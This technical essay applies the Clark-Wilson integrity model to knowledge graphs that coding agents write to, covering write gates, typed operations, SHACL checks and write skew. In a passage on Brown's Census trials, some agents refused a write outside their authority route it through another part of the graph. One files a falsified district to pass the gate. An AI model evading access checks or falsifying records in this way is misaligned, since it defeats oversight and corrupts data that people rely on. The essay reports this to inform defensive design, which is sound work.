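Some graph stores rely little on an agent's account of the code because a fixed program reads the code itself. *Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that builds a graph of a project's files, its functions and the calls between them. The tool uses a parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts, and then matches each call to the function it refers to.

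The tool runs the full build in one database transaction, so the database saves all of the changes or none. When someone edits a file, the tool deletes the facts it took from the old version and parses the new one. This comes close to Clark and Wilson's well-formed transaction.

Even a fixed program can't always determine which function a call refers to, because two functions may share a name. The tool tries six matching methods and gives each a confidence score, from 0.95 for an exact match through the file's imports down to 0.30 for similar spelling. Vogel and colleagues found that the three most reliable methods handle about 80% of calls in well-structured projects. A company could set a minimum score for the links it protects, but its graph would then omit some real calls.

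The parser also misses connections that arise only when a program runs. In a test on 31 projects, each in a different language, an agent with the graph scored 0.83 for answer quality and used about a tenth as many tokens as an agent that searched the files, which scored 0.92. The agent with the graph did worst on a C project with many macros (shorthand that is expanded before the code is compiled), where it scored 0.58 and the file-searching agent scored 1.00. A link's absence from such a graph is therefore weak evidence that no link exists.

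Before each release, Codebase-Memory's developers run checks that include virus scans and tests with 23 hostile or malformed requests. These checks mainly help to show that the program is safe to install, not that the links in its graph are correct. Agents can also change what the program stores in a few ways. One of its 14 tools deletes a project's whole graph, and another manages records of design decisions. The graph can be rebuilt quickly, since indexing 49,000 items takes about six seconds, but a parser can't recover the reasoning behind a design decision from the code.

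GitLab (2026), whose platform hosts code and manages its release, offers a larger graph called Orbit. It combines parsed code with GitLab's records of proposed changes, test runs, deployments and security findings. An agent that queries Orbit sees only what its user is allowed to see. According to a GitLab bug report, *Orbit API*, the query service is read-only, so an agent can't use it to add a false triple.

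An agent can still affect Orbit by changing what it describes. If an agent switches billing-api's code to quickpay and someone merges the change, Orbit will index it. According to GitLab's documentation, Orbit indexes only the default branch, the main version of the code, so it ignores unmerged code. Copilot Memory, by contrast, can retain facts from pull requests that people closed without merging, and relies on the later citation check to keep agents from acting on them.

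The merge therefore serves as Orbit's write gate for facts about code. If the company requires someone to review every merge, that review also helps protect the graph. But if an agent can merge its own work, Orbit will index whatever the agent merges, including a dependency that the security team never approved.

### Comparison with the nine rules

Koch reviewed coding agents, security products and related research up to 23 September 2026. He found strong components for nearly every part of the problem, but no public system that combined requirements for evidence, policy, independence and authority in a single contract. The six stores here show a similar pattern. In the table below, "partly" means a system applies a rule in a weaker form or to only some writes, and "absent" means its documentation describes nothing that serves the rule's purpose. The E1 ratings concern only whether writes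 must take a fixed route, since C2 covers certification.

All six "met" ratings are for enforcement rules, which fits the 1987 workshop's greater confidence in enforcement. Copilot Memory meets E2 because a user's write access to a repository determines whether Copilot may store facts about it. This permission is broad, so a developer who can prompt Copilot to store a fact about file names can also prompt it to store one about security approvals. Orbit meets E2 because agents can query only the data that their users may see.

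The "partly" ratings for C2 reflect tests and audits that the developers ran on their own systems. The two code-based graphs get some credit for C4 because a project's version history lets people rebuild an earlier state of the graph. Copilot Memory and Orbit partly meet E4 because administrators control the settings or permissions, but the same administrators can use agents to make changes.

| Rule | MCP memory server | Copilot Memory | SAP's system | cq | Codebase-Memory | GitLab Orbit |
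|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: checks establish that all protected data are valid | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| C2: someone certifies each procedure | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| C3: permissions separate duties | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| C4: a log lets people reconstruct each change | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
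| C5: procedures validate or reject every input | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| E1: only the listed procedures can change data | Absent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met |
| E2: access depends on user, procedure and data together | Absent | Met | Partly | Partly | Absent | Met |
| E3: the system authenticates each user | Absent | Met | Met | Partly | Absent | Met |
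| E4: only certifiers change permissions, and they cannot run what they certify | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |

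## Which facts to constrain and how to verify them

Four of the six stores have nothing that implements rule C1, which covers verification procedures. To write such a procedure, a company first has to decide which facts to constrain. It then needs something to test those facts against, and for some of them very little is available.

### Dividing the graph

In a knowledge graph, it makes sense to constrain relations rather than entities, because some facts about an entity may need constraints while others don't. The company could constrain billing-api's dependsOn triples and still let agents add working notes about the same service. Storing the triples and the notes in separate named graphs would make the constraint easier to enforce.

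The company should constrain approvals because people and programs act on them without further checks. It must also constrain every fact that its invariant relies on. The invariant applies only to production services, so the graph needs a triple such as (billing-api, runsIn, production). If agents could edit that triple freely, one of them could delete it and then add quickpay. The search for unapproved libraries would find nothing wrong, because the graph would no longer list billing-api as a production service. The schema and check definitions need protection for the same reason.

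Constraining the whole graph would take a lot of work, because each constrained relation needs a certified procedure and a way to verify the result. Agents also need an unconstrained place to record guesses. *Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in a system that attaches testable descriptions to functions in code. For three small Python libraries, the system had 17 human-confirmed descriptions, while automatic extraction produced 169 items. Of 26 test changes to the code, 11 touched a confirmed description and all 26 touched an extracted item. Gao recommends extraction for breadth and confirmed descriptions for high-value code, such as business rules and security checks.

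An unconstrained fact can become constrained later. Suppose an agent writes a working note that billing-api seems to use quickpay. Under rule C5, record-dependency could take that note as input, look for quickpay in the build file and the list of approvals, and either add a dependsOn triple or reject the note.

### Verification as a second safeguard

Clark and Wilson called verification another example of separation of duty, in comments that NIST, the US standards agency, published with the findings of the 1987 workshop. If two distinct procedures protect the data, someone must subvert both to corrupt it without detection. Verification may reveal the damage late, but they thought it would still deter tampering.

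The company gets this benefit only if the two procedures are independent. If its verification procedure read build files with the same parser as record-dependency, a parser bug could put a wrong triple in the graph and then cause the verification procedure to accept it.

Clark and Wilson also wanted verification to compare the data with the outside world. One workshop group asked for rule C1 to explicitly cover both internal and external checks, and noted that external checks might involve manual work such as counting stock. For example, the company could ask the security team every few months to confirm the graph's list of approved libraries.

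### Checking structure

The simplest checks need only the graph and a description of what it should look like. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a web standard for writing such descriptions. The current version dates from 2017, and W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026) is a draft of its successor. A SHACL shape specifies its targets, such as everything of type Service, and lists the constraints each target must meet. A validator then checks the graph against the shapes and reports any violations.

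This shape requires every service to have exactly one owner, which must be a team:

```
ex:ServiceShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Service ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:ownedBy ;
    sh:minCount 1 ;
    sh:maxCount 1 ;
    sh:class ex:Team
  ] .
```

The validator would report a service that has no owner, two owners, or an owner that is not a team. But it would skip a service that an agent entered without a type, because the shape applies only to things of type Service.

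Another shape could express the company's invariant about approved libraries, although it couldn't detect an invented approval.

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measures how much such checks miss. It tests them on the queries agents write to search a graph, rather than the facts agents add, but the errors are similar. In queries to UniProt, a database of proteins, the researchers swapped one item for another of the same type, much like naming the wrong team. Checks based on UniProt's published ontology flagged only 3.1% of these faults. They flagged none of the 245 faults that changed a query's meaning but kept its form, such as replacing a minimum with a maximum.

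### Checking vocabulary

Agents can also invent relations. If an agent writes (billing-api, requires, quickpay) instead of using dependsOn, the search for unapproved libraries would miss quickpay because it covers only dependsOn triples.

OWL, the main web standard for ontologies, makes an open-world assumption, which means that a statement missing from the graph may still be true. A relation that the ontology doesn't mention is therefore not an error. A closed-world check treats the list of permitted relations as complete and rejects anything else. SHACL shapes ignore relations they don't mention unless their author marks them as closed. W3C gives the example of a closed shape for people that allows only a social security number, an employer and a type.

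Brown's Quipu database does this with a yes/no query that checks whether the schema declares every relation on a record. In his test, the query caught an invented relation that open-world validation would have accepted.

Closed vocabularies can also reject legitimate facts, because published schemas are often incomplete. Orzechowski and colleagues ran their checks on 3,630 correct queries, and type checks alone wrongly flagged 1.1%. Adding rules about which types each relation may connect raised this to 6.1%, and requiring the ontology to declare every term raised it to 15.0%. In Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, the ontology omitted four relations that the data used at least 15,000 times each. Before using a closed-world check to refuse writes, a company would do well to run it on its existing graph and add any legitimate relations it flags to the schema.

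A record can pass both kinds of check and still be false. Brown asked Claude-based agents to file census records, including one for a household in a district where they had no authority to write. In one of 12 trials, an agent filed the household under a different district. The database accepted the record because no rule stated which district the household belonged to. To catch the error, the database would have needed another source for the household's district.

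### Checking agreement with a source

For dependencies, the company has such a source in the build file. A verification procedure could read each service's build file again and compare it with the graph. Let F be the set of libraries in the file and G the set in the graph. The two sets should be equal, and any difference takes one or both of these forms:

- G − F contains libraries that are only in the graph. An agent may have invented them, or the service may have stopped using them.
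- F − G contains libraries that are only in the file, so the graph lacks their dependsOn triples.

If an agent switched billing-api from fastpay to quickpay without updating the graph, fastpay would appear in G − F and quickpay in F − G. F − G is particularly useful because a missing triple can hide a breach of the invariant, and a check that tests only the triples already in the graph would never find the missing one.

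In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) made comparisons of this kind across 3,346 open-source projects. They checked claims from the instruction files that developers write for coding agents against the code. Of 41,090 mentions of files and folders, about 5% pointed to paths they couldn't find, but they estimated that only 2.2% were real errors. Even a simple comparison with a source can therefore raise false alarms.

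Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of the code may import which. At least 33 of these (18%) were already broken on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The researchers concluded that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has.

If the graph and the build file disagree about a dependency, the graph is wrong and a program can correct it. But if the build file lists a library that nobody has approved, the code or the approval process may need to change. A program that updated the approvals to match the build file would approve whatever agents had already installed.

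### The four facts about billing-api

| Fact | What the company can compare it with | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (billing-api, dependsOn, fastpay) | The build file, which a program can read again | Whether the service still calls the library |
| (billing-api, ownedBy, Payments team) | The decision of whoever assigned the service | Whether the team can still look after it |
| (fastpay, approvedFor, production) | The security team's own record of its decision | Whether the decision was sound |
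| The note that retries stop at three because the bank rejects a fourth call | The retry limit in the code | Whether the bank really rejects a fourth call, and whether that is why the limit is three |

A program can recompute the dependency, but ownership and approval hold only because someone with the authority to do so decided them. The code's history might show that the Payments team makes most of the changes to billing-api, but another team could be responsible for it. The verification procedure has to check for the decision, either by finding a signed record or by asking the person who made it. That record should be stored where agents can't write, because an agent that can invent an approval can also invent evidence for it.

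The retry note is the hardest to verify. Clark and Wilson recognised that some data have no obvious counterpart in the outside world, such as weather or election forecasts, which nobody can check until the time comes. They suggested that their model might work best only where the data can be compared with an external reality.

The bank's behaviour is external to the company's programs, and they can't easily observe it. An engineer could ask the bank, or try a fourth call if the bank offers a test system. The team's reason for choosing three is even harder to confirm. The company should probably constrain only the record of the note's author and date, and leave the note's content unconstrained so that no certified procedure treats it as established.

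### Checking before the write or at the time of reading

Researchers disagree about when to check facts. *Always-On Agents* found that work on agent memory rarely treats validation as a separate step before agents can use a fact, and mostly relies on filtering facts when agents retrieve them.

The main argument for checking a write before it commits is that no reader receives a fact that fails the check. Brown ran the same script of writes, including six deliberate defects, with and without checks. All six defects ended up in the database without checks, and none in the database with them. The test covered only errors that somebody had anticipated with a rule, but these are the errors a company can prevent with the least effort, by checking once per write instead of once per reader.

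Checking at write time also lets the database retire an old version of a fact when a new one arrives. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. When a store kept every version, semantic search ranked an outdated one first for 53% of questions. Reordering the top two matches by date put the current version first for 92.5% of questions, but the top five results still included both a current and an outdated version for 97.4%.

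Those leftovers made the language models that read the results less accurate. Murshed compared two methods that returned the same first result for every question, but one also kept the old versions. When the results showed no dates, keeping the old versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for another. *STALE (2026)*, a study of outdated memories, likewise concludes that retiring old facts at write time matters more than stronger correction when agents ask questions.

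Checking at read time can catch facts that became false without anyone writing to the graph. If a developer edits billing-api's build file, the old dependsOn triple may be wrong even though it passed every check when an agent added it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale (2026)* studied active projects whose instruction files still named paths that a later code change had moved. Ghimire and Damian found that developers fixed 61% of outdated path claims, mostly in the same commit as the code change, and left the rest.

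Checking facts when an agent reads them can catch such errors without a curator and avoids work on facts that no agent uses. GitHub gave similar reasons for Copilot's citation check, saying that a separate curation service would be complex and costly and would still need a way to handle later changes at read time.

Agents may not verify facts if verification is optional. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave language models six memories from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two. One memory contained a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn. The models looked up its source in about a fifth of episodes. In the main run, 77% of their decisions followed the outdated restriction. When the experimenter reserved one of the two lookups for that source, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150.

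In a later experiment, the problem eased when the models had more lookups. They chose the source 17% of the time with two lookups and 89% with four. But an agent working with hundreds of triples will rarely be able to check most of them, so the system should run the important checks itself.

Read-time checks also don't detect missing triples, because an agent can verify only the triples it receives. To find out whether any production service uses an unapproved library, the agent needs a graph that somebody has already compared with the build files.

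A company can combine the two approaches as long as readers take account of what the database recorded at write time. Graphiti, which builds graph memories for agents, marks a fact as invalid when a newer one replaces it, but Murshed found that Graphiti's default search ignores the mark.

Approvals and ownership are best checked before the write, when the system can demand evidence of the decision. An agent that reads an approval at night can't ask the security team about it. The company would still need to update these records when the security team withdraws an approval or a reorganisation moves a service to another team. The system can check a dependency against the build file both when an agent records it and when an agent relies on it. Neither check can confirm the reason given in the retry note, but a read-time check could warn an agent that the limit in the code is no longer three.

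### Executable Code Knowledge

The workshop group that wanted external checks in rule C1 also suggested labelling data with the date and time of its last verification. Gao's Executable Code Knowledge does something similar for facts about code. A developer adds a description to a Python function of the rule it implements, when the rule applies and the tests that support it. In Gao's example, the rule gives VIP customers 10% off orders above 100, and a test confirms the discount.

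The system runs the tests and records the time, the result and a set of hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of content, and it almost always changes if the content does. Gao then defines three properties:

- A description is *fresh* if the hashes of the function, the stated knowledge, the conditions and the list of tests all match those from the last validation.
- It is *supported* if it has at least one test and all of its tests pass.
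- It is *valid* if it is both fresh and supported.

When a description goes stale, the system reports which part changed. Gao made 50 relevant changes across the three libraries, and the system detected all of them. It flagged no descriptions as stale after 17 unrelated edits in the same files. A plain copy of the same rules detected none of the 50 changes because it had no link to the code. The edits were artificial and the libraries small, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would raise false alarms in daily use.

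A hash can cover too much code or too little. An early version of Gao's system hashed whole files and wrongly marked descriptions as stale after unrelated edits. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, found the same problem in generated test projects with 96 behaviours each. Checking by file flagged about 88 behaviours as doubtful when a change had affected only about 17. Gao's source hash now covers only one function, so it would stay the same if the function read its discount rate from a table elsewhere and somebody changed that table.

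EA-Graph instead ties each claim to the particular code and values it depends on, down to a single table entry. If one of these has changed and the new content is unavailable, the system marks the claim as unprovable. Its design also separates the strength of the evidence from freshness. A language model's claim can't receive the top grade until a program extracts the fact again or somebody verifies it by observation.

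The company could apply these ideas to its own graph by tying the dependsOn triple to a line in the build file and recomputing the triple whenever that line changed. As Gao acknowledges, passing tests would not prove that a description is true. An agent that could edit the tests might also make a false description pass. Gao therefore wants a person to review each description before agents treat it as authoritative.

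The retry note could link to the line that sets the limit. If somebody raised the limit to five, the system would mark the note as stale. But if the bank began to accept a fourth call, the code wouldn't change, so the note would remain fresh even though its reason was no longer true. A separate grade for evidence would at least show agents that nobody had verified the reason.

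## Procedures that check a write before it commits

The company needs a program that checks facts before they enter the graph, and a way to stop agents from bypassing it. In the Clark-Wilson model, that program is the transformation procedure.

### Raw queries and typed operations

Databases that follow the W3C graph standard usually accept changes written in SPARQL, the standard's query language. An agent with permission to send SPARQL updates could move billing-api from fastpay to quickpay like this:

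```
DELETE { ex:billing-api ex:dependsOn ex:fastpay }
INSERT { ex:billing-api ex:dependsOn ex:quickpay .
         ex:quickpay ex:approvedFor ex:production }
WHERE  { ex:billing-api ex:dependsOn ex:fastpay }
```

The third line approves quickpay. The company could keep approvals in a separate named graph that the agent can't change, but the agent could still write any dependsOn triple. Nobody could certify this way of writing to the graph, because each query is a new program that no one has inspected.

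A typed operation does one job and accepts only certain kinds of input. The company might turn record-dependency into an operation with four inputs: a service, a library, a build file and a line number. The agent supplies the values, and the operation does the rest:

1. It checks that the service and the library exist and that each name matches only one thing.
2. It opens the build file and checks that the line lists the library.
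3. If the service runs in production, it checks that the library has an approvedFor triple.
4. If every check passes, it adds the dependsOn triple and records the file version, the line and the agent's identity as evidence.
5. If any check fails, it changes nothing and returns the reason.

The operation reads the build file directly because a quotation supplied by the agent would be unconstrained data. It also contains no code that writes approvals, so no input can make it approve quickpay. The certifier has only one short program to inspect.

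*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents sixteen operations of this kind for managing software systems, each with a list of conditions and a fixed effect. Granting a role, for example, requires an approval, an authorised requester and a user who doesn't already have the role. The database tests the conditions and makes the change in a single command.

There is some evidence that agents also work better with such tools. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a system that agents could control only through a general command line. Their software gradually built a library of 25 typed tools, and the agents completed 63 of 71 tasks instead of 45, in 20% less time. The software also managed conflicts between agents, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement. Because the software created the tools during the work, a company that followed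 rule C2 would have to certify each one before agents used it on constrained data.

### Quipu's write gate

Brown's Quipu database puts its checks in a write gate. An agent can propose any set of facts, and the gate tests the graph that would result. Brown describes these steps:

1. Quipu opens a savepoint, a point in a database transaction to which it can return, and stages the proposed facts.
2. It finds the policies that cover the types of thing the write touches. If there are none, it runs no policy checks.
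3. It runs each policy's test, a yes/no query, on the graph as it would look with the new facts.
4. It commits the facts if they pass. Otherwise it returns to the savepoint, which removes them.
5. It saves a signed record of the decision in a separate transaction, so that the record of a refusal survives, and gives the agent the reason.

Quipu also checks that the writer has authority over the target named graph, and some policies block a write until a person approves it.

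The company could write its invariant as one of these yes/no queries:

```
ASK {
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?service ex:runsIn ex:production ;
             ex:dependsOn ?library .
    FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?library ex:approvedFor ex:production }
  }
}
```

The query returns yes if no production service depends on an unapproved library. Brown found that a query must also specify the right named graph, or it may search an empty one. This query would find no violations in an empty graph, so it would let every write through. Whoever certifies the rules therefore has to check which graph each query searches.

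Testing the resulting graph can catch combinations that a test of the existing graph would miss. Suppose refunds-api is a new service that isn't yet in production and has no recorded libraries. An agent proposes two triples together, (refunds-api, runsIn, production) and (refunds-api, dependsOn, quickpay), while quickpay is still unapproved. Each triple passes a test against the existing graph, because the service has no unapproved libraries to keep it out of production, and a service outside production may use any library. The query fails only when Quipu has staged both triples.

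A gate like this reduces what people have to certify under rule C2. If the database tests each resulting state, a faulty procedure can't commit an invalid state, so people can concentrate on certifying the gate and its rules. Clark and Wilson hoped for this kind of shift from certification to enforcement. The gate still couldn't detect an invented approval, so the company would benefit from using both typed operations to limit what each agent can change and a gate to catch operations that go wrong.

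More established graph software can check writes too. RDF4J's *Validation With SHACL* describes how this open-source toolkit for graph data tests SHACL shapes whenever a transaction tries to commit. It identifies which shapes the changes could affect and fetches only the related data. If it refuses the commit, it returns a report with the item, the value and the shape involved. A setting can turn validation off for a single transaction, so the company would have to prevent agents from choosing their own settings.

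### The Census test

Brown tested the gate with Census, a scripted task in which three writers file records for three districts. The writers were ordinary programs, so every run was the same. The script mixed 100 correct writes with six faulty ones:

| Planted defect | Check that refused it |
|---|---|
| A record without its required source | A SHACL shape |
| A write to a district outside the writer's authority | The authority check |
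| A write on another party's behalf that exceeded that party's authority | The authority check |
| A record that broke a stated policy | The policy's query |
| A write that was valid against the existing graph but invalid in combination | A query on the resulting graph |
| A fact with an invented relation | A query that requires the schema to declare every relation |

The median write took 0.7 milliseconds with the gate off. With the gate on, it took 1.3 milliseconds if no policy covered the write and 2.7 milliseconds if one did. All three times are negligible compared with the time an agent takes to decide what to write, but writes to a larger graph could be much slower. The time Quipu needs to combine facts in a query grows with the square of the graph's size, and the query for unapproved libraries has to combine facts about services, dependencies and approvals. Brown reports that one query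 across two links took 133 seconds, although a prototype that held the data in memory cut this to 0.15 milliseconds.

Brown wrote the database, the rules and the defects himself, so the test can't show how many of the errors agents make in practice would break a company's rules.

### How models responded to refusals

In Brown's 12 trials with Claude-based agents, four models each attempted a five-action task three times. The agents couldn't see the rules and learned about them only from the gate's refusals, after which they could revise their work once. One record was for a household outside their authority, and no honest edit could make it acceptable.

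| Model | Accepted at first | Accepted after revision | What it did about the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 4, 2 and 2 of 5 | All submitted records | Dropped it twice and filed it under the wrong district once |
| Sonnet 5 | 4 of 5 each time | 4 of 5 each time | Tried another part of the graph each time |
| Opus 5 | 4 of 5 each time | 4 of 5 each time | Resubmitted it each time with a note about the problem |
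| Fable 5 | 4 of 5 each time | 5, 5 and 4 of 5 | Used an authorised route once and tried another part of the graph twice |

When a write was refused over labels or vocabulary, the models always corrected it in a single revision. Brown writes that the gate caught all five attempts to put the household in another part of the graph. His figures don't quite fit that claim, because two Fable 5 trials ended with everything accepted and only one of them used the authorised route.

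In the trial, one false record passed because the gate had no rule to catch it. Haiku 4.5 filed that record after the gate had refused the true version. An agent can use the reason for a refusal to fix a real mistake, but it can also use it to work out which detail to falsify. The trial covered one task and one family of models, so it gives little idea of how often this would happen elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues found a clearer benefit from giving reasons when they studied how four small open models responded to a system blocking writes that had become unsafe. When the system reported only that the record's version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy, the models retried the write in 48.2% of cases. Supplying current data reduced this to 26.6%. Also reporting that a condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition and its current value reduced it to 1.6%.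 The system would have blocked the retries anyway, so the explanations mostly reduced wasted effort.

### Two writes that are valid alone

Even with a write gate, record-dependency and withdraw-approval can each pass their checks and together break the invariant. Suppose the security team has now approved quickpay and billing-api has switched to it, so no production service uses fastpay. Suppose also that refunds-api has gone into production. One agent runs record-dependency to add fastpay to refunds-api while another, working for the security team, runs withdraw-approval on fastpay.

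The invariant requires fastpay to be approved (A) whenever a production service uses it (U). At the start, A is true and U is false.

- record-dependency requires A to be true, and makes U true.
- withdraw-approval requires U to be false, and makes A false.

If the procedures run one after the other, whichever runs first causes the other to fail its check, and the graph stays valid. The trouble comes when they overlap:

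| Time | record-dependency | withdraw-approval | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that fastpay is approved | | U false, A true |
| 2 | | Finds that no production service uses fastpay | U false, A true |
| 3 | Adds the dependency | | U true, A true |
| 4 | | Deletes the approval | U true, A false |

Both checks used the earlier state. Checking the resulting state wouldn't help either if each procedure worked on its own copy of the graph. U and A would both be true in one copy and both false in the other. Each copy would satisfy the invariant because neither would contain the combination that breaks it.

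This is why the 1987 model needed its procedures to run one at a time. Certification shows that withdraw-approval is safe if the graph doesn't change between its check and its write. Here the dependency was added between the two, so the certification didn't apply. Clark and Wilson gave a related reason. A procedure may leave the data temporarily invalid while it runs, like a bookkeeper who has made only one of two matching entries, and another procedure might start before it finishes.

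Database researchers call the fastpay problem write skew. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) illustrates it with two doctors on call who both ask to leave. The database checks each request against data that shows the other doctor still on call, so it grants both and nobody is left on call. Databases can prevent this with serializable isolation, which guarantees that overlapping transactions have the same effect as running them one at a time in some order. Under this guarantee, if each transaction keeps the data valid when it runs alone, any mixture of them will too.

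Companies can't assume their database works this way. PostgreSQL, the widely used database that Ports and Grittner worked on, defaulted to a weaker setting. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes an Amazon database that offers only snapshot isolation, in which each transaction reads from a fixed copy of the data and fails only if another transaction has changed the same item. The fastpay procedures change different triples, so both would succeed. The paper also notes that few customers of Amazon's Aurora databases choose serializable isolation for live systems.

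In Ports and Grittner's tests, the extra protection of PostgreSQL's serializable setting reduced performance by less than 7% compared with snapshot isolation. The company could instead keep snapshot isolation and make both procedures update a revision number on fastpay. Both would then change the same item, so the database would reject one of them.

By default, RDF4J makes writers that use snapshot isolation commit one after another, so it would test the second fastpay write against a graph that already included the first. According to its documentation, this is typically two to four times as fast as serializable isolation. It protects only rules that the company has written as shapes, because a check inside record-dependency's own code would already have run by the time of the commit. According to RDF4J's *Class ShaclSail*, companies can turn this protection off to process more transactions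 per second. The protection is incompatible with the bulk validation that RDF4J uses automatically for very large transactions.

Typed operations make these conflicts easier to find in advance. Ten operations give 55 pairs to check, including each operation paired with itself. Ports and Grittner explain that this analysis was impractical at the Wisconsin court system, where more than 20 programmers were writing new queries for a database with hundreds of tables. If agents write their own queries, nobody can list the pairs beforehand.

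*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that write skew can't occur in its formal language for agent programs. If the starting data satisfy the declared invariants and the program follows the language's typing rules, every state the program can reach also satisfies those invariants. The guarantee covers only declared invariants.

### Minutes between reading and writing

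Database transactions usually take milliseconds, but an agent might read that fastpay is approved, spend ten minutes changing refunds-api's code, and then record the dependency. That leaves far more time for someone to withdraw the approval before the write.

A database could lock fastpay's approval for the whole ten minutes, or it could let the agent continue and reject the write at the end if anything the agent had read had changed. Lyu and colleagues tested both methods on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same data. With locks, agents became stuck waiting for each other 0.81 times per trial, and the work finished only 1.04 times as fast as when the agents took turns. Checking at the end caused 0.95 restarts per trial, made the work slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens. With no coordination, only 13% of trials produced a correct result.

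Agents also read widely, so many of the changes that trigger a restart are irrelevant to their work. Lyu and colleagues therefore notify an agent of a change and let it decide what to repair. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns, with accuracy within 5% of that method. But in 5% of trials, the model they tested misjudged whether a notification was relevant. For constrained data such as approvals, the database would still need a check that doesn't depend on an agent's judgement.

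*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) is more favourable to locks, based on 900 sessions with GPT-4o that compared locking, snapshot isolation and no concurrency control. In its design, an agent that can't get a lock abandons the operation before making the main call to the model, so it wastes little work. It recommends locks where a wasted call would be worse than a missed contribution. In three of its sessions with snapshot isolation, an agent read an early version of a ticket and passed its conclusion to another agent without writing anything itself, so the database had no write from the first agent to check.

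Checking a write just before it commits also requires a list of what the agent read. *S-Bus* (2026) reconstructs this list from agents' HTTP requests, so the list would omit a file that an agent opened directly from disk.

The company can avoid most of these problems by keeping the agent's thinking outside the transaction. The agent would work without a lock, and the record-dependency procedure would reread the approval when the agent called it. What the agent remembered about fastpay would count as unconstrained data. The transaction would then last only milliseconds, however long the agent had been thinking.

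Zheng and colleagues compared three checks that a procedure could make before a write commits. The first requires that nothing in the whole database has changed since the agent read it, the second that the particular record hasn't changed, and the third that the conditions for the write still hold. They ran 3,520 scripted writes for each check on a PostgreSQL database. All three checks blocked every unsafe write that the stated conditions covered. Of the 1,600 writes affected by changes that made no difference to safety, the whole-database check blocked all of them, the record check blocked 80%, and the condition check blocked none.

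The check and the write also have to form a single step. In the same experiment, some procedures checked the conditions in one command and made the change in another. When the researchers deliberately changed the data between the two commands, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. With more natural timing, the figure never exceeded 0.2% because the gap between the commands was short.

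A version check works only if the system stores the version number of the record the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues let models supply the number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had read. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed. The problem disappeared when the system stored the number instead.

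Conditions also have to be complete. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, such as an approval that expired while the agent was working. The condition check missed all five. The cruder record check caught three, because in those cases the record had changed.

One of the missed hazards closely resembles the fastpay example. A procedure deletes a file that nothing refers to while another program adds a reference to it. Even when the deletion command included a test for references, the database deleted a file that was in use in all 100 trials where the operations overlapped. Requiring both programs to lock the file's record before checking anything fixed the problem, and raised the median deletion time from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds. In the company graph, record-dependency and withdraw-approval should likewise each lock fastpay's record, make their checks,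 write, and then release the lock.

### A commit protocol for merging records

Some writes depend on more evidence than a procedure can quickly reread. One example is entity resolution, or deciding whether two records describe the same thing. If an agent mistakes fastpay-core for the approved library fastpay and merges their records, fastpay-core gains an approval that nobody gave it.

Beránek (2026), in *Constraining the Commit Boundary*, proposes a protocol for such merges:

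1. A supervising program uses the company's policy to determine what must be true for the merge, so the agent can't choose an easier test.
2. It checks whether the evidence supports that particular claim. Three web pages that repeat one announcement don't count as three independent sources if the records show their common origin.
3. It issues an authorisation tied to the exact operation and to the current versions of the graph, the evidence and the policy.
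4. It makes the merge in an isolated candidate graph that other agents can't use.
5. It tests the candidate against the policy and the evidence. A contradiction leads to rejection, and insufficient evidence leaves the records separate for now.
6. It commits the merge only if all the versions still match at that moment. Otherwise it discards the candidate and starts again with current data, up to a fixed number of attempts.

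If the connection fails during the commit, the supervisor waits until it knows whether the merge went through, which avoids applying it twice.

This would prevent the fastpay conflict if both procedures used it. Withdrawing the approval would change the graph's version, so the supervisor would reject the commit that adds the new dependency, and its next check would show that fastpay was no longer approved. The isolated candidate graph wouldn't be enough by itself, because each procedure's candidate would satisfy the invariant.

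Beránek describes the protocol as a concept that nobody has built or tested, so there is no direct evidence of how well it works. Beránek proposes measuring how often it would commit on an outdated authorisation and how often it would have to retry. Retries could be frequent, since any commit changes the graph's version and any newly retrieved document changes the evidence's version. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, 16 programs kept changing the data, and 70% of their changes were harmless. The whole-database check let 3.5% of attempts finish safely, compared with 77.8% for the check on conditions.

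The company could reduce retries by having agents finish their research before they request authorisation, because the versions only need to stay the same between that request and the commit. It could also reserve the full protocol for merges and other changes that are hard to reverse, and use the simpler condition check for routine dependencies.

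## Which agents may write

Even after the record-approval procedure is certified, rules E2 and E3 are needed to stop the wrong agent from running it. E2 restricts each procedure to listed users, and E3 requires the system to check who they are.

### What counts as the user

In the 1987 Clark-Wilson model, the user in an access relation was a person at a terminal. For a coding agent, the user could be the language model, the software around it, the running session or the person who started the session.

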